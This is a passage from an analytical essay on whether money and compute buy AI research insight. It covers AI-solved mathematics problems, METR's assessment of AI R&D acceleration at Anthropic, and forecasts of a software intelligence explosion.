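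| Navier–Stokes | Published strategy, steering between groups | 88 hours, about 10,000 agents | Several million dollars |
| Cohen–Lenstra case | A mathematician's guidance | Not given | Not given |
| Riemann hypothesis | The approach and early direction | About six weeks | Not given |

Mathematicians had expected several of these problems to need rare insight. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao said in March that he was fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis required a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. In October, he suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came exactly six months after a language model first settled a fairly famous problem, Erdős's unit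 distance conjecture. Problems that people had failed to solve for decades were solved soon after capable models and large budgets became available. This is strong evidence that more resources can produce at least some kinds of insight.

### The missing failures

It is much harder to say how strongly insight responds to spending, because companies choose which results to announce. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main questions nobody had made progress on for at least a decade. The company put the cost below $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving them. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each proof cost up to $20,000. If one in a thousand succeeded, each cost up to $2 million.

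In October, OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 families full solutions and another 27% solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, which is still very cheap for problems of this kind.

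The 6% could be too low or too high. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved others. But OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. One count lists 127 results with a computer-checked proof, and another lists about 156.

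Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems its model failed to solve. I think a list of those problems would be more informative than any single proof. If they were much like the solved ones, more compute might eventually solve them too. If they all seemed to need a concept that nobody had yet defined, that would suggest a kind of insight that more compute doesn't readily produce.

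The Navier–Stokes run is weak evidence about whether insight can be bought. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem. But OpenAI had moved agents away from those problems after the Euler result, so they never received a full attempt.

Companies occasionally reveal the failures behind a success. In August Claude found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that the employee running the session mostly sent encouragement. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and gave the vetting to 60 subordinate agents.

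A low success rate matters little when attempts are cheap. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), recorded on 26 July, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich imagined giving an AI 1,000 problems and getting a 1% success rate. That would produce ten good papers a year, which would be a fantastic career for a person. A low success rate is a bigger problem in AI research, because testing an idea can take a training run. If one idea in 650 works and each test costs $10,000, finding one that works costs $6.5 million on average.

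### Better models or bigger budgets

Companies applied better models and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. OpenAI changed models in the middle of the Navier–Stokes run. A fair test would keep the model and the problems fixed and vary only the compute.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, attempted the same 48 very hard problems twice, once through its web app and once in Epoch AI's own setup. It solved six each time, and eight different problems across both runs. If each run had solved six problems at random, the two together would have solved about 11. The second run mostly repeated the first, the sort of duplicated effort that a λ below 1 represents. But two runs with slightly different setups are far too few to estimate λ.

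Some evidence also suggests that better models solve more research problems. OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a fixed set of research problems, while the model was still in training. By OpenAI's estimate, it solved at least three more as training continued. People sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts, so training doesn't account for all of the improvement. By October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had moved on to thousands of open problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks no longer distinguished between models.

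Some results didn't need a new model or a large budget. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable both proved one of them in ordinary chat sessions, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that a problem has a solution helps, so this wasn't a fully independent discovery, but it suggests that someone could have had the proof earlier by asking a model. The Navier–Stokes effort also began with a rumour that someone had succeeded, though the rumour was wrong about which problem Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved. Some of the progress that seems to come from compute may therefore come from choosing the right question.

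On this evidence, a better model seems to matter more than repeated attempts by the same one. Money can also buy better models by funding training and research, but the limits on those still apply to progress in mathematics. The results also don't show what it would cost to solve harder problems. The Navier–Stokes proof cost thousands of times as much as a typical October result, but OpenAI was in a hurry and doesn't know whether it needed so many agents. None of these releases plots the number of problems solved against spending, and Dent notes that OpenAI didn't publish the compute used for each problem. OpenAI could produce much of that curve by running one model on the same 4,000 problems for 3, 30 and 300 hours each.

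### Solving stated problems and creating concepts

Somebody had already stated all these problems precisely, which isn't true of many scientific questions. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed this with Patel before September 2026, while an AI solution to a Millennium problem was still hypothetical. He compared large bodies of theory to mountains. A model that knows every field might find a bridge between two existing ones, but building a new one takes a different skill, coming up with the right new concepts. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms before anyone could ask the question that connected them and led to the proof.

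Tao made a related distinction in September, just before OpenAI's announcement, when he wrote that solving problems is "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding. In his post of 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026), he ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof of the Euler singularity. The proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force followed a path that experts had expected, but still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean.

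Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. The proof therefore seems to connect existing fields more than it creates a new one. But Alpöge describes some of the starting ideas as new, and it is too early to say how much of the argument is. The proof had 17 million lines on its release, and a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so people may soon be able to find out what the new ideas are.

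The distinction is also less sharp than it seems, because a solution can contain an idea that people use elsewhere. Kontorovich said that a week after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, mathematicians used techniques from its solution to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. So AI had produced reusable ideas by July, although people had posed the original question and recognized the second use.

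The missing breakthroughs in AI fall between these two kinds of work. Researchers can name a goal, such as a model that keeps learning after training, but they can't write it as a statement for Lean to check. Even a major theorem about computation may not help them soon. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training a neural network. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations about threefold if nothing else changed. In practice other overhead grows, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an assessment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster.

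### More papers and more insight

The rapid rise in the number of papers is a poor measure of insight. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. The public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 in November 2026, even though the conference had limited each author to five. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now requires a video in which an author explains the work. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar response from theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward.

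The doubling at STOC could reflect more ideas, more papers per idea, or more authors who now find it worth submitting. The number of advances in the October release also depends heavily on what is counted. Its 722 manuscripts nearly equal a year's submissions to STOC before the surge, but they contain about 234 full solutions. Leech and colleagues count 90 problems from an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open problems, and at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

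This also makes the returns to research harder to estimate. Some estimates for AI software measure research effort by counting papers or the people who publish them. When one model can write hundreds of manuscripts in a few weeks, neither count is a good measure of effort, and the number of papers is an equally poor measure of how many ideas the research produced.

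## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI companies can measure research much better than outsiders who count papers. They know how many people worked on each model, how many chips it used, what the experiments found, and how good their unreleased models are. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, access to such records. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for this kind of work.

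METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people.

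### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of those models finished training between July and October. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

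METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would contribute 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace.

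There is little public evidence for the 80%. The timing fits, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Claude also went from doing almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026 to doing about a quarter by August, under human supervision. But METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and it thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

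METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress within 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident in that conclusion. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The public part is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup, and whether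 AI caused it matters more for whether money can buy insight.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI has started to settle the most famous open problems.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, so the statement was narrowly true, but KSL reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the policy's threshold.

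### Other reasons the line might be steeper

With so few models, the estimate depends on where the faster period begins. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page by hugobowne, gives slopes for models up to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Growth doubles from 14.8 to 29.6 points a year if the faster period begins at Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than quadruples if it begins two models later, at Claude Opus 4.6. METR repeated its own analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and found about a doubling in nearly every version.

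Ord, the philosopher who compared reinforcement learning with inference, interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the main evidence Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't see the other evidence, so they can't weigh it against Ord's argument.

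In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in the Mythos jump to human research, and that the people involved had little help from the models of the time. So a sizeable part of the first months of acceleration came from human insight and a bigger model. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which describes the current acceleration, but it means the case that AI caused the acceleration rests mostly on the models that came after Mythos Preview.

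Anthropic may also have been catching up. Naam found that Mythos moved Claude from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them on Epoch AI's index. A company that trails its rivals can improve faster than the leader because it already knows what is possible. METR accepts this possibility, but suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

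The acceleration looks much smaller at OpenAI. ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents alone had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect at OpenAI. However, much of the increase in use is too recent to have influenced models that have already finished training.

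The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, because of a new way of training models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which came from the new training method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best index score rose by 90%. AI did little AI research at that time, so faster progress alone isn't enough to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development or researchers have found a better method.

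### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's result as correct and works out what it implies about the researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. If physical compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra progress in effective compute. Suppose each used to supply half. Doubling the total then means going from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.5, so software must improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
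2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Doubling it takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up now needs to be about 10-fold, and calls this very uncertain.

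Cotra compares a 10-fold speed-up here to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up serial labour acceleration. It is 4-fold if a company would be as happy with its AI as with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

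The first two steps fit in one formula. If overall progress is *a* times as fast, software used to supply a share *s* of it, and compute has weight γ in research, then

labour speed-up = [1 + (a − 1)/s]^(1/(1−γ))

With s at one-half, small changes in the other two numbers matter a great deal:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour speed-up, γ = 1/3 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
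| 1.3 times as fast (METR's low figure) | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 1.8 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 5 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The formula also assumes that labour can keep making up for a shortage of compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.83 instead of 1, tripling software progress takes a 12-fold speed-up in labour rather than a 9-fold one. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can triple progress.

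Cotra's second step also assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments stayed on the old trend, but METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments as the trend predicted, a 4.5-fold speed-up in labour would be enough to triple software progress. Some of the acceleration would then come from buying or reassigning chips, which would still support the view that spending buys progress but would be weaker evidence about AI researchers.

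### Measuring the speed-up directly

Staff at Anthropic have reported roughly the speed-up that Cotra calculates. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain in productivity isn't the same as the company's.

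METR has good reason to be wary of people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In its 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the result is now weak evidence about AI's usefulness, but it still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing. It added that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

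Code output gives a lower figure. In June Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, infers that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that AI doesn't write longer programs for the same job. The first assumption is the obvious weak point, because people tend to write more low-value code when writing it takes almost no effort. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

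OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, which is probably a better question than how productive they feel. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person worth about 1.7. That is far below 12, but the two figures answer different questions, since losing colleagues also removes some duplicated work, and researchers may find it hard to imagine working without agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports an answer that suggests a higher figure. In it, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model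 than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

OpenAI's researchers use agents as though they were valuable. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the company's public prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. By then, each day agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. Money is directly buying research labour here, but it is less clear how much research progress that labour produces, because the agents' hours vary so much in value.

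### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September, two months before METR's report, Naam argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a simple feedback model where AI supplies a fraction k of all progress and the rest would happen anyway, progress is 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would be without AI, and the loop sustains itself when k reaches 1. Naam's estimate then implies a k of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would be making progress only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

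METR's estimates imply a much larger factor. If AI contributes 0.72 out of 1.9, k is about 0.38, and the loop would have to be 2.6 times stronger. On Ord's reading, with the same 80% attribution, k is 0.23 and the factor is 4.4, close to Naam's range.

However, AI could raise the pace once and then stop raising it, so the extra speed from each further improvement matters more than the current share. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity for each point on the capabilities index. Suppose Anthropic's index rose 30 points in the past year and its researchers went from no speed-up to Cotra's 10-fold. Each point then raised their productivity by 8%, about half the threshold. Reaching 15% would have taken a 66-fold speed-up. With a 4-fold speed-up, each point would have added under 5%, about a third of the threshold. METR's findings therefore suggest that Naam's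 September estimate was too low, but they don't put the loop above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

Naam's other evidence came from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's first report on the subject. OpenAI sampled a random 2% of its researchers' conversations with agents from January to July, according to a LessWrong discussion of the report. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. On tasks estimated to take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam put the agents' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, at about 15 minutes.

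Benchmarks suggest much longer horizons. METR estimated three hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon roughly doubles with each five points on Epoch AI's index, which would give GPT-5.6 Sol about four hours, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's own work. The AI 2027 scenario put the horizon at about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times the OpenAI figure. After METR's report on Anthropic, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* updated the comparison with newer data, which gave 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. It found that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied.

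These figures are a strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as descriptions of real research, but they are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds research up. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. By October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher time. If a task takes three hours by hand and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, a 46% success rate saves about an hour per task on average. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement may not come from better models.

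METR's report therefore answers one part of Naam's argument, because it describes a large acceleration at a company where people still run the research, but it doesn't answer his point about autonomy. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data needed at least one human intervention, and agents that need help on most long tasks can't yet carry out weeks of research alone. Naam also replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much of it came from AI.

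### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea and said models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

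Most also think they are better than the agents at judging which directions deserve attention, though one said he had no confidence that this advantage would last. The agents' success rates are consistent with the majority view. In the November data, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents also still struggle to plan experiments, and that work they present as finished can need a lot of correction.

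But getting an insight requires testing an idea as well as having it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If people supply the ideas and AI makes testing them less work, people can test more of them, including ones that nobody would have spent a week on. Spending more money can then produce more insight even if no AI is especially original. The gain stops growing once people run out of ideas worth testing or chips to test them on, unless AI starts to supply good ideas too.

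### What one company's acceleration implies about r

Cotra's third step can be turned around to estimate r, the returns to research. Suppose that software improves x times as fast as before and has already got D times as far as the old pace would have taken it. With λ at 1, research effort must be x times as large to give the higher speed, and a further D^(1/r) times as large because the remaining ideas are harder. If labour and compute have equal weight, the effort has to be squared to get the labour:

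labour speed-up = x² × D^(2/r)

At the old pace, by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. If the faster pace has lasted six months, the formula gives these values of r:

| Software progress | Labour speed-up | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 12-fold | 1.1 |
| 2.5 times | 12-fold | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 12-fold | 8.7 |
| 2 times | 24-fold | 0.7 |
| 3 times | 24-fold | 2.6 |

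With equal weights, a software intelligence explosion needs an r above 2, or above 1 if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Every row of the table is compatible with METR's findings, yet the table has values above and below each threshold. If AI doubled the pace of progress but made Anthropic's staff less than 12 times as productive, that would imply a higher r, because less effort would have produced the same progress.

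Very low values of r are much harder to reconcile with METR's result. If r were 0.3, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the US economy, even doubling software progress for six months would take a roughly 260-fold speed-up, which nobody at Anthropic reports. So if METR is right about the cause, ideas in AI are not getting harder to find nearly as fast as in the economy as a whole. That conclusion fails if the acceleration came mainly from catching up, a few human breakthroughs, or more chips for experiments, because the formula would then count progress that had other causes as the result of AI labour.

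Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez describes a similar sequence, in which two years of progress at the old pace takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving went on forever, the whole sequence would take 12 months. Like Yudkowsky's calculation for chips, this assumes that every step makes the next one faster. That is true if r is far enough above the threshold, but the past year's data can't establish that it is. Anthropic also kept adding chips throughout, whereas the theory of a software explosion assumes a fixed number of chips.

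The next few models should be more informative. Agents' working hours at OpenAI rose 11-fold between May and October, and if the same is happening at Anthropic, far more AI labour has gone into the models now in training than into those METR examined. If Anthropic's index keeps rising about 30 points a year despite the extra labour, diminishing returns are offsetting it. If the index speeds up to 45 or 60 points a year without compute growing any faster, r is probably above the threshold.

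## What forecasters and researchers conclude

An r above 1 means that AI research would speed itself up, but it gives neither a date nor a stopping point. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines r with two more numbers in a simulation. It begins when AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour and the same chips as before. Each run draws a value for three inputs:

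- the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8
- the returns to research, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and a 60% chance of being above 1
- the distance to the limits of efficiency, from a millionfold improvement to one of 10^16

As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on.

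Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both compute and software. They attribute half of that progress to software, so getting three years of progress from software alone requires as much software improvement as six years at the recent pace would bring.

| Progress | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed-up simply persisted |
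|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

The last column keeps the same range of initial speed-ups but omits both the feedback loop and the limits. Omitting them barely changes the one-year results, because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down. The feedback loop matters mainly for short bursts. The best-known result, a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, therefore depends less on r than on the assumption that 900 times the labour on the same chips makes software improve several times faster. This assumption requires compute to be a weak limit. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, the value at which extra labour never hits a ceiling.

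The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster overall progress would be, and their answers averaged 5-fold. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14-fold. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software is about four orders of magnitude from matching the efficiency of human learning, but how far it could improve beyond that is largely guesswork. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation is more useful for ruling out scenarios. For example, thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or a new paradigm that doesn't depend on effective compute.

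### A model built around research judgement

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, models the years before full automation as well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs, then allows for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research.
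2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes every human researcher at the company unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

Limited compute for experiments links the first two stages. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of chips to run them, so further gains in coding help less and less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest runs, improvements in taste alone make the acceleration self-sustaining, because taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In other runs the acceleration dies down, and reaching superintelligence takes more chips.

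This represents research better than treating one great researcher as equivalent to many average ones. But it assumes that research taste keeps improving as effective compute grows, so that progress is never held up at any stage by a missing idea. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, named continual learning and data efficiency as plausible gaps, and wouldn't have been surprised if AI had made only a small part of the progress needed to reach human level in either.

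The forecasters adjust the model's output. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. The 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. The project's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The new one gave 2032, mostly because it represented AI's help with research differently, so a forecast can evidently move by several years with little new evidence about AI.

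In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the forecasters had lost some confidence in using the time horizon as the starting point for their forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether it would be finite. They also considered how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI revenue grows, but their forecast dates barely changed.

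### The revision of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. Kokotajlo thought at the time that there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. Now the whole group thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

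They reached a date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the extra speed-up from each capabilities-index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
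| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all start from Anthropic's recent pace or from what Anthropic and its staff have reported. Several are conservative in that they leave out further acceleration from automation. The first row includes it but is probably the least reliable, because keeping only the runs that match the new observation assumes that the model was basically right and that events followed one of its unlikely paths. That row's date also moves later if the runs must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

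Someone who trusted the August model should have doubted METR's figure instead. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A 4% prior probability that the speed-up was real would then rise only to about 14%. Lifland and colleagues trusted METR more than their model, which is reasonable because many of the model's inputs were guesses. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

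Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but later had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, so Anthropic's experiment compute has probably grown faster than its old trend. Doubling that compute relative to the trend would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

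Tadepalli also checked what the reported productivity gains would imply. If AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. On the same assumptions, the trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers reported imply that AI makes each researcher only 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%. Combined with the doubled experiment compute, this makes progress roughly 1.4 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. OpenAI's answers may not hold for Anthropic, though, and Tadepalli expects the true gain from AI labour to be somewhat higher.

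Tadepalli also objects to the last step in the forecast, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. METR studied AI research, so its findings can't show whether that step would happen soon. People who expect it to take a long time usually point to data that companies would have to collect from the outside world, and faster research at Anthropic wouldn't solve that problem.

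### Patel and Erdil

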